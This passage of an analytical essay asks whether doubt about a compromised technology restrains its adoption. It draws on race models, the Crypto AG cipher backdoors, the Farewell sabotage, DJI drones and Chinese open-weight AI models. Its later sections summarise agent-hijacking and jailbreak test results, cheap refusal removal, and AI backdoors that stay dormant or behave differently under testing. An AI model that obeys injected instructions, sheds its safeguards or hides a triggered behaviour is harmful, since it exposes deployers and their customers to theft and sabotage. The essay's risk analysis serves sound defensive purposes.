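The results on secrecy depend on the states choosing once, with no chance to react. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and slow down, and visibility makes restraint easier. Leading AI developers fall somewhere in between because they release models often enough for rivals to measure them but keep their strongest models private.

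### Laggards who gamble

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, find that helping a laggard to catch up can make a race less dangerous, although we would expect the reverse if close races are dangerous. They model two states that learn more about a technology over time and can use it at any point. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. If it waits long enough, it will learn how to make the technology completely safe.

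A simplified version shows why the side that is behind in a race might not wait. Suppose a disaster would do it 100 units of harm, losing would do it *C* units, and it is sure to lose if it does nothing. If it fields an immature weapon, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 percent chance of losing. The expected harm from the gamble is 10 + 0.6*C*, which is less than *C* whenever *C* is above 25. If the chance of winning is only 2 percent and the risk of disaster is unchanged, the gamble makes sense only when *C* is above about 83.

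The most dangerous laggard is one that hates to lose and is still capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety. A laggard that is far behind gives up, while one that catches up can be more careful because it has a good chance of winning later with a safer version. A leader facing a capable laggard may also take more risks, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster that harms them both.

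This seems to contradict the finding that states cut safety when they learn they are close, but the two analyses differ in whether states can wait. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' analysis choose only once, with the skill they have, so an equal rival gives them a reason to cut safety now. The states that Stafford and colleagues describe can keep learning, so a state that is level with its rival can hope to win safely later. A deployer is closer to Stafford and colleagues' states if it expects better methods of inspecting models in a year or two, and closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' if it thinks the race will be over by then.

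Stafford and colleagues also find that a small improvement in safety can make a race more dangerous. In one example, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and one state is ahead. If each use of a state's most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back until the one behind catches up or one of them masters the technology. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each use safer but raise the chance that the race ends in disaster.

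This is another case of risk compensation. It suggests that doubt can hold a competitor back until a modest safety improvement makes it willing to take more risk. Further improvements make the race safer, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can. The size of the effect depends on having only three levels of knowledge, which makes behaviour change in jumps. Real organisations would probably change more gradually.

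### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

All these results depend on how people find out that a model is unsafe. In the worked example they learn by testing, so waiting is useful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about society as a whole. In their model, a new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the new technology may prove disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, and they learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology.

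They also assume that some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back if a disaster happens. It is therefore best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In their main example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the adopting industries could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output.

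According to their formulas, only about 3 percent of industries should have switched after 20 years and 29 percent after 30. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth justifies more caution because a more capable technology does more damage, and because society loses less by postponing benefits that are growing quickly. This holds only if the damage is large; if it is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

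Private firms adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm bears half the damage if the total is four times its output, and a smaller share if the total is higher. About 92 percent of industries in that example would have switched after 30 years. Industries may also switch in the wrong order, since those that could do the most harm to other people may have the least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough, while letting other industries choose freely.

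Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on being able to learn about AI's harms without using it. Learning this way works for many products, such as medicines, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a laboratory test might show that AI makes it easier for students to cheat, but not how schools and students would adapt over several years.

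Suppose AI benefits society by 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 100 in each period of use. If society can't learn whether AI is harmful, adopting it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. If one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful and society can then stop, trying it is worthwhile if that chance is below about 18 percent. Gans therefore concludes that when people can learn only by using AI and can reverse their decision, they should adopt it sooner.

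Irreversibility weakens this conclusion but doesn't always overturn it. In Gans's analysis, people who think the technology is probably worthwhile should slow down if they can't reverse adoption, but people who think it probably isn't may still want to adopt a little of it to learn more. If they can learn in the laboratory instead, learning is never a reason to adopt faster.

For the payment company, Gans's argument applies best to page layouts, and Acemoglu and Lensman's to changes that move money. But both analyses, like that of Choi and colleagues, treat the absence of bad news as evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. That inference fails for a backdoor, which can stay inactive both in tests and in use.

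## Buyers who suspected their technology: cipher machines, stolen designs and insecure software

Formal models need a probability of harm that everyone knows. Past buyers usually had only rumours, a few odd test results and a supplier who denied everything. Their choices are a different kind of evidence on whether suspicion makes people give up something useful.

### Crypto AG and the customers who stayed

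A cipher machine scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War many governments bought theirs from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They paid about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Daily Herald reprinted.

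Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* explains that the agencies weakened the algorithms in most of the machines, rather than having the machines reveal their keys. Codebreakers who knew the weakness could read the messages if they had enough computing power. By 1980 America's National Security Agency (NSA) could read 96 percent of the messages it intercepted from Crypto AG's electronic machines, compared with about 7 percent for new machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival.

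Several customers found weaknesses in Crypto AG's cipher machines. In 1976 the Italians and Egyptians found that the cipher in one model was weak. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how to break another. In June 1979 the Argentine navy found a flaw in the company's flagship HC-500 series, four months after a Crypto AG engineer worked out that 100 characters of known text were enough to break it.

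The Italians, Egyptians and Argentines received an improved algorithm that the NSA could still break, though with more effort. The company seemed to these customers to be correcting an honest mistake. The agencies had planned for this. They wanted weaknesses that would pass ordinary statistical tests and that the company could blame on human error if anyone found them. The Argentines wanted to use the flaw to read their neighbours' messages, and asked the company not to warn those neighbours.

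After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina concluded that its enemies had read its messages. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies had recruited to design less obvious weaknesses, flew to Buenos Aires. He admitted that an old voice scrambler was insecure but insisted that the main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying.

In 1986, President Reagan said publicly that he had "irrefutable" evidence that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin discotheque. His description of messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin suggested that the Americans had deciphered them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG machines. Yet Crypto Museum reports that American codebreakers read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages in 1988, although the Washington Post gives that figure for the whole of Iran's war with Iraq.

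### Why suspicion did not make them leave

A government that distrusted Crypto AG still had to send secret messages, so it needed something better to send them with. Let *p* be the chance that spies can read its present machines, *r* the same chance for the replacement, *L* the harm if they can, and *K* the cost of switching. Switching is worthwhile when

(p − r) × L > K.

Suppose a foreign ministry thinks its cipher machines are 60 percent likely to be compromised (*p*), a compromise would cost it $20 million (*L*), and switching to other machines would cost $3 million (*K*). If it thinks a rival's machines are 50 percent likely to be compromised (*r*), switching would reduce its expected loss by only $2 million, so it keeps the machines it has. If it could build its own machines and put their risk at 30 percent, the reduction would be $6 million, enough to justify switching. A rumour that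 spies have infiltrated the whole industry raises both *p* and *r*, so it may not change the ministry's decision.

The alternatives were hard to judge. When Chile threatened to buy from another company, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing the NSA would back him. Egypt did buy from another firm, Mils Electronic of Austria, which the BND controlled at the time. Crypto Museum is unsure how far the agencies could influence Mils machines, since most used a method that is unbreakable in principle. Gretag would have been a much safer choice around 1980, but customers had no way of knowing that.

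States able to make their own machines could avoid the problem. Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and most of Crypto AG's Iraqi business disappeared. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*.

Crypto AG's customers kept machines they suspected, as people who think competition overrides doubt would expect, but competition explains little of this. The customers were not racing to adopt cipher machines before their rivals. They stayed because they needed a machine, accepted the explanations they were given and could not identify a safer supplier. Some never got round to replacing their equipment.

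### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In March 1992 Iranian authorities arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, on a routine trip to Tehran. Bühler knew nothing about the company's owners, but the Iranians held him for nine months and, according to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, questioned him three times a day. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that secured his release.

Accounts differ on why Iran arrested Bühler. The Washington Post investigation treats the arrest as Iran finally acting on its suspicions, and the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives a similar explanation. But Crypto Museum reports that the Iranians accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and illegal use of alcohol, and never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the killing of a former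 Iranian prime minister. Both motives may have played a part, since Iranian officials had already questioned Bühler in 1986 after the American strikes on Libya. If the CIA was right, though, the arrest is poor evidence of how Iran responded to doubt about its machines.

Bühler came home suspicious and talked to journalists. In March 1994 he appeared on Swiss and Austrian television with a disguised former head of research whom Crypto AG had fired after he strengthened the machines it sold to Syria. The company's chief executive denied everything on the same programme. Swiss police investigated and found no grounds to go further. This would have reassured customers more than it should have, because a Swiss official had told the CIA that he could ensure that any investigation found no manipulation.

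At least half a dozen countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Argentina, Italy and Egypt had found or complained of weaknesses more than ten years earlier but remained customers. Public accusations therefore seem to have led them to act when private technical evidence had not, possibly because an official can explain away a flaw known only to specialists but would look negligent for ignoring one reported on television.

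Iran was not among the countries that left. According to the CIA's internal history, it "resumed" buying from Crypto AG "almost immediately". "Resumed" implies that Iran had stopped for a time, so the episode does not show that it ignored its suspicions altogether. As the company's owner, the CIA was well placed to know about sales, but it also had a reason to play down the damage to its operation. Swissinfo reported that the newspaper NZZ had analysed Swiss export licences for encryption equipment, but only from 1997 onwards, which is too late to test whether Iran returned at once. Sales figures also wouldn't show whether Iran kept its most sensitive messages off the machines.

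Der Spiegel (1996) reported that Crypto AG was under suspicion and that Reagan's evidence had apparently come from deciphered Libyan messages. Yet the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde regarded the allegations as "just rumors" when he bought the company's international business in 2018. He told the Post he was reassured that the company had government customers, because he assumed they had tested the machines and would have left if they had found anything. Each customer could have reasoned the same way about the others, and if so, their continued buying showed only that they trusted one another's judgement.

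### Stolen designs and the Farewell affair

Crypto AG's customers didn't know that a foreign power owned their supplier. The Soviet officers who stole Western technology knew that they were taking it from an adversary, so they had more reason to expect tampering.

In 1970 the KGB set up a directorate to collect foreign science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. By the early 1980s they had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for. The West learned this from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence under the code name Farewell. France shared the documents with the United States in 1981, and the CIA then had a list of what Line X still wanted.

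In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss describes a plan he proposed in January 1982, when he was an economist on the staff of the National Security Council. The CIA would let Line X obtain the products on its list, but would first alter them so that they seemed genuine on arrival and failed later. Weiss thought the plan would "succeed even if compromised", because if a double agent revealed it, the Soviets would probably suspect and reject everything Line X had collected.

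Suppose Line X collects 1,000 designs, 50 of which the CIA has altered. If the Soviets suspect nothing, they use 50 faulty designs. If they learn of the plan but can't tell which designs are faulty, they must either test all 1,000 or throw away 950 good ones. Either response could do them more harm than using the faulty designs.

There is little evidence that the Soviets came to distrust their stolen technology. By Weiss's own account they never detected the operation, so discovering it can't have made them suspicious. They suffered losses because they trusted the designs. Weiss reports that altered chips went into Soviet military equipment, workers installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

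Soviet collection did slow down, but this was because the CIA warned its NATO allies about Line X, which collapsed in Europe when about 200 officers and their sources were expelled or exposed. The Soviet Union remained far behind in computing, and Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser later put the gap at 15 years. But it had been more than a decade behind in the 1970s, when its factories already had poor quality control, and American export rules had barred it from buying the most powerful computers since 1974. It is therefore unclear how much suspicion contributed to the gap.

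The Soviets had good reasons to be suspicious. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a front company and filled the shipping container with sandbags, but Line X carried on. The KGB also uncovered Vetrov's spying before his execution in 1983, so it could have guessed that the West knew what technology the Soviets were looking for. Weiss gives no sign that Soviet engineers began rejecting the material after that. They had few alternatives, because their own designs were years behind and they could not legally buy the best Western ones.

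The best-known claim about the affair, that the sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia, is also the least certain. William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, made the claim in a column printed in the Taipei Times (2004). It is disputed, and Weiss's published account mentions the flawed pipeline turbines but no explosion. Even if the claim is true, it is evidence that sabotage did damage, not that suspicion made the Soviets slow down.

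### Why insecure software wins markets

The insecurity of 1990s software was public knowledge. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that the software sold well anyway because of the economics of the market. He begins with three features of that market.

 

A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, because other developers then write software that works with it. The first copy costs a great deal to make, and later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have built their work around a program find it expensive to switch.

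Together these features tend to give most of the market to one company, usually one that arrived early. A developer who spends an extra year on security may lose customers to a faster rival. Anderson sums up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it rational. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers a new product needs to attract, so a company trying to win the market has a reason to leave it out and let users deal with the consequences.

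Buyers' doubts don't necessarily correct this. Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company can't recover the cost of careful work if customers can't recognise it. Doubt then lowers the quality of the software people buy, but they still buy it.

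The person who chooses a product may also not be the one who suffers when it fails. Anderson writes that managers often knowingly buy defective products from well-known suppliers because doing so is unlikely to get them fired. The effect of who bears the loss is clearer with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

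### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft was Anderson's main example, and within months of his paper it stopped developing new Windows features so that it could look for security flaws. Earlier, in July 2001, it had learned of Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another) that infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. A second worm, Nimda, followed. Researchers then found a major flaw in Windows XP within months of its release, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014).

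The research firm Gartner warned customers to "run, don't walk" away from Microsoft's web server, according to TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014). Michael Howard, a security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of it, but he does not say how many. Howard also describes a smaller, earlier pause in late 2001, when the team building Microsoft's .NET software stopped development to train its engineers and look for flaws.

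In January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that security now came first. He gave a commercial reason in his memo, saying that people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of the company's work if its products weren't trustworthy (quoted in eWeek, *Microsofts About-Face*). In February the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server product. Directions on Microsoft (2002) expected the halt to last a month. Gates later told customers that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped for two months, which amounts to about 1,400 years of work, and that the security drive had cost over $100 million so far that year (InternetNews, *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*).

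The timing fits Anderson's argument. Microsoft paid for security after it had won the market, when a delay was less likely than another worm to drive customers away. The halt applied to new development, so customers could keep using the insecure products they already had. The halt is therefore good evidence that visible harm and the threat of losing customers can make a powerful supplier slow down, but weak evidence that doubt makes users give up a product.

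The pause led to lasting changes. Lipner and Howard's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) describes how Microsoft made such security reviews a standing part of development and added a final review by an independent team. It reports that outsiders found fewer flaws in software that had gone through the process, though both men worked for Microsoft. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), written at the end of the initiative's first year, was more sceptical and called it partly a public relations exercise. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, the SQL Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes in 2003, although a patch had existed for months. Many users had evidently not installed it.

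Anderson had argued that searching for flaws one at a time would probably have limited results. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. A defender who can test for 10 million hours will find about 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. (Anderson's paper has 100,000, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.) An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one, and the defender has probably missed it. Anderson thought it better to remove many flaws at once, for instance with a new compiler, the tool that turns programmers' code into a working program. Microsoft's compiler team had begun work on such defences after the worms of 2001.

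### What made people act

| | Crypto AG | Farewell | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | Low, because eavesdropping leaves no trace on the machine | Failures visible, but easy to mistake for poor workmanship | High, because worms spread in public within days |
| Substitutes | Rival machines of uncertain safety; home-built ones for states with the skill | Soviet designs that were years behind | Other web servers, but few easy replacements for Windows |
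| Who paid | Governments whose messages the agencies read | Factories and armed forces that used the designs | Mostly users, until some threatened to leave |
| Response | Many stayed for years; at least six suspended or cancelled after publicity | No evidence that the Soviets rejected the designs | Some customers reconsidered; Microsoft halted new development |

Suspicion had the most effect when the harm was public and easy to trace to the product. Argentina blamed its cipher machines after losing a war but still accepted Widman's explanation, so visible harm was not enough by itself. Buyers also needed an alternative they had reason to think was safer. The same is true of later buyers who distrusted Chinese drones and AI models, and of armed forces that found security flaws in their own weapon systems.

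Who was harmed also matters, but it explains less. Crypto AG's weak ciphers harmed the governments that bought them, which should have made those governments careful, but they could not see the harm. Microsoft's users could see the damage from its insecure software but could not easily hold the company responsible, except by switching to other products.

Three famous cases can't establish how often suspicion stops people from using a technology. Buyers who quietly avoided a suspect product leave little evidence, and nobody knows how many more machines Crypto AG would have sold if its customers had trusted it completely. But the cases count against the idea that doubt reliably stops people. They also suggest that deployers may keep using a suspect AI model even when no competitor is pressing them, because every alternative seems equally doubtful.

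A payment company that doubts every AI model can give the work back to its engineers, at least while it still employs enough of them. The foreign ministries had no such alternative when they doubted every cipher machine, so doubt should restrain the company more than it restrained them. If the company dismisses its engineers, its position becomes much more like that of the ministries.

### Products that did not choose their actions

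The comparison with AI has an important limit, because none of these products chose its own actions. A weakened cipher machine exposed only the messages typed into it, and an insecure web server did no harm until an attacker found it. An AI agent with access to live systems can cause harm without an attacker, and a misaligned one may look for opportunities that nobody foresaw.

AI models are also harder to inspect. The Argentine navy could find the weakness in the HC-500 because the machine followed a fixed algorithm and worked the same way whether or not anyone was studying it. An AI model doesn't follow a fixed algorithm of this kind, and it may behave differently when it is being tested. Microsoft could patch a known flaw in Windows, but a developer who finds a harmful behaviour in a model can't be sure that further training has removed its cause.

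A government that bought 100 cipher machines from Crypto AG also knew roughly how much it relied on them. A payment company can give its AI agent new permissions in an afternoon, so it can come to rely more on a suspect product without anyone making a decision as deliberate as signing a purchase contract.

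## Chinese drones and Chinese AI models

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, people who buy DJI drones or download DeepSeek's AI models know whom they are dealing with. Both companies are Chinese, and American officials have repeatedly warned buyers about the risks. Many use the products anyway because they are cheap and work well.

The warnings cover three risks. The product may send its users' data to a company that has to obey the Chinese government, hackers may be able to take it over easily, and its maker may have tampered with it. A buyer can limit leaks by running the product offline and can test how well it resists hackers, but can't reliably rule out tampering.

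### The US Army's ban on DJI drones

DJI had at least 70 percent of the commercial drone market in 2017, according to Defense One's *The US Army Just Ordered Soldiers to Stop Using Drones* (2017). In May of that year, a US Navy office warned that adversaries could watch the drones' video or take control of them, and that a control station connected to the internet could send images and flight records to servers abroad. CyberScoop's *Navy letter shows military worried about unknown vulnerabilities in DJI drones* reports that the office admitted the Defense Department had "minimal technical information" about the drones. The office recommended covering the camera, keeping the control station off military networks and staying away from adversaries and sensitive areas, but it did not tell units to stop flying the drones.

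Ten weeks later the Army went further. It ordered troops to "cease all use" of DJI products, uninstall DJI's apps and remove the batteries, according to the order printed in sUAS News' *US Army calls for units to discontinue use of DJI equipment* (2017). The Army had approved DJI products for flight more than 300 times, but one official told Defense One that the ban might cause only minor trouble. On the battlefield the Army relied more on drones from AeroVironment, an American company. Because the Army could give up DJI with little disruption, it could act on a suspicion that nobody had fully investigated.

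Nine days after the order, the Army softened the ban with a second memo, which allowed exceptions once a plug-in for flying DJI drones with military software had passed a security review, according to sUAS News' *US Army walks back DJI decision (slightly)* (2017). The Pentagon later extended the ban to all the armed forces.

DJI had also given its customers a new reason for doubt in May 2017, when it told them to register their drones or lose speed, range and live video. DJI called this a safety measure, but it showed that the company could still weaken a drone long after selling it.

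### Ukrainian pilots with few alternatives

DJI drones were more dangerous for Ukrainian pilots than for the US Army, but the pilots had less choice about using them. The drones broadcast their own position and the pilot's, and DJI sold a receiver called AeroScope that picked up the signal. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, accused Russia of using AeroScope to aim missiles at pilots. DJI replied that it made its drones for civilians and that the broadcasts were one more reason not to use them in war, according to DroneXL (2022). DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine that April, Fortune (2022) reported.

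Pilots kept flying, but they carried their drones away from their own positions before switching them on, and flew low at first. One pilot said he knew of three others who had died in rocket strikes after the Russians tracked their drones, according to DroneDJ's *Could Russian use of AeroScope drive Ukraine pilots from DJI drones* (2022). He hoped to get American drones instead.

Other users tried to stop the broadcast itself. Researchers had shown in 2018 that it could be turned off, although DJI had insisted that it couldn't. In May 2022 programmers released free software that hid the drones from AeroScope, according to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022). A member of the Ukrainian unit Aerorozvidka told RFE/RL that the unit had built its own drones largely because of AeroScope. But both armies still widely used DJI's Mavic 3.

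The pilots' decision could make sense even though their fear was justified. Suppose that each month, flying a DJI drone exposes a unit to a 1 percent risk of a rocket strike but spares it a 3 percent risk of a surprise attack. The unit should keep flying it until it has a safer drone. Wartime competition kept the pilots flying despite their fear, but the fear still changed their methods.

The workarounds created new doubts, because pilots who no longer trusted DJI's software had to trust the people who modified it. In 2023 Russian programmers released their own modified Mavic 3 software, which also switched off the broadcast. Hackers later broke into the servers that distributed it. The programmers called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low" but told operators to disconnect their terminals, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian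 drones*.

DJI advertised and sold AeroScope, so it is not evidence of tampering. The pilots were responding to a known danger, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what people do when they suspect one.

### American users in peacetime

American police forces, farmers and utilities bought DJI's drones even though they were not fighting a war and could have bought others. In 2021 even federal law enforcement agencies were buying them, according to Axios' *U.S. government buying risky Chinese drones* (2021).

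Official findings did not give them a clear reason to stop. The War Zone's *Pentagon Clears Some Chinese-Made Drones For U.S. Government Use* reported that a 2021 Pentagon analysis of two DJI models made for government use had found "no malicious code or intent". That July, the Pentagon called the finding "inaccurate" and said that nobody had authorised its release. An earlier study for the Department of Homeland Security had been unable to examine the drones' hardware and software in depth. DJI had added stronger encryption and a way to disconnect the drone from the internet, which reduced the risk of leaks but did not show whether DJI had tampered with anything.

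The federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components in December 2025. By then DJI's drones were in use at power grids, water systems and energy pipelines, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Its joint report with another House committee compares this with the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Congress was warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it.

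### What testers found in Chinese AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI. Several governments, including Australia's in February, then banned DeepSeek from official devices. Some American government departments did the same, but companies could still use Chinese models, according to press coverage quoted on Slashdot.

DeepSeek's app and website pose an obvious data risk because they send whatever a user types to DeepSeek. A 2025 congressional report called them a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. But a company that downloads the model and runs it on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything, so it largely avoids the risk that a ban on the app addresses.

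Weak resistance to attack is different, because it is part of the downloaded model. In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, not the company's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). In a test of agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

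The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to promote American AI. That is a reason for other testers to repeat the work, which they can do because anyone can download the DeepSeek models.

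A newer Chinese model did much better. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and selected the most promising for each situation. None of these succeeded in the final test. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model also held up longer than other open-weight models against a program that kept inventing new attacks, though not as long as closed American models. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how easily attackers can hijack it, so buyers have to test each one.

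There is much less public evidence of deliberate tampering. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This resembles a backdoor triggered by the topic, but it could also be an accidental result of training a model to avoid those topics. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Some of that slant may be intentional, but it affects what a model tells its users and is not evidence of hidden sabotage in, say, payment software.

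None of this proves the models are free of backdoors. CAISI's hijacking tests measure whether an outsider can take over an agent, not whether its developer left a hidden trigger. The House report has a classified annex, which may contain evidence the public has not seen.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the House report on 20 November 2026. It examines three companies as case studies. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which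 makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading online library of open models. Downloads measure use only roughly, because an engineer may download a model, try it and delete it, while a company may serve millions of customers from a single copy. Spending is no better a measure. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

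All three companies gave the committees documents and briefings. None immediately replied to Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs did not dispute that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for tracing where a model came from, and test Chinese models systematically. They also want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted experts who called the committees'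 earlier questions to DoorDash political.

### Why companies choose them

Price partly explains this, but it isn't always decisive. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). But GPT-5 mini is a closed model, so customers can't download it and run it themselves. Companies that want an open-weight model have fewer good American choices. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

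Open weights offer protections that a DJI drone never did. A company can run an open-weight model on computers with no outside connection and train it further on its own data, whereas with a closed American model it has to send its data to the supplier. DJI could threaten to cripple drones it had already sold, but nobody in China can switch off or alter a copy of Qwen on a server that Airbnb controls. That copy will also keep working if Alibaba changes its terms for later versions.

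Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI did so on its own servers, and an independent developer identified the Moonshot model inside Composer 2 before the public knew about it. But neither inspection nor retraining can rule out a well-hidden backdoor. The freedom to modify a model also helps attackers. According to the House report, someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

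Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said there were "no disadvantages" to Chinese open models, according to Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies always ignore security when something costs less at the start. Airbnb is a partial exception, because it runs its Chinese models on American servers. It may have done so for reasons other than security, such as speed or privacy law, but the choice removed much of the data risk.

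### Adoption without much autonomy

A company can use a Chinese model widely without delegating much to it. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries are advice if an employee reads them and decides what to do. Its assistant has more autonomy if its replies reach guests without an employee's approval, and much more if it can also cancel bookings or issue refunds. The number of exchanges doesn't show which of these it may do, and DoorDash's $5,000 threshold doesn't show how much autonomy a model has either. A model that sorts a million restaurant photos may cost more to run than one that approves a hundred refunds, but the one approving refunds has more autonomy.

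The distinction matters because the same weakness can be a poor reason to reject a model but a good reason to restrict it. Suppose attackers send the payment company's agent 100 emails a month to hijack it. An American model would follow the instructions in one of them, and a Chinese model that is 12 times easier to hijack would follow those in 12. The Chinese model would cost the company $50,000 a month less to run.

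If the agent can move money and each successful attack costs $10,000, the Chinese model adds $110,000 a month in losses, and the company should not use it. If the agent only drafts replies for an employee to check, each successful attack may cost $100. The Chinese model then adds $1,100 a month in losses and is a much better deal.

The chairs' proposed limits on federal work and critical infrastructure follow similar reasoning, because they focus on uses where failure would do the most harm. But restricting where a model may run is less precise than restricting what it may do. At a power company, a model that summarises maintenance reports is less dangerous than one that can switch off part of the grid.

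Composer 2 raises a different problem because Cursor's customers, who decide how much the coding agent may do without approval, couldn't consider its Chinese origin until the independent developer discovered it. Doubt can't restrain delegation if the people granting permissions don't know they have a reason to doubt. A bill of materials would help these customers by showing where the model came from, but not whether it was safe.

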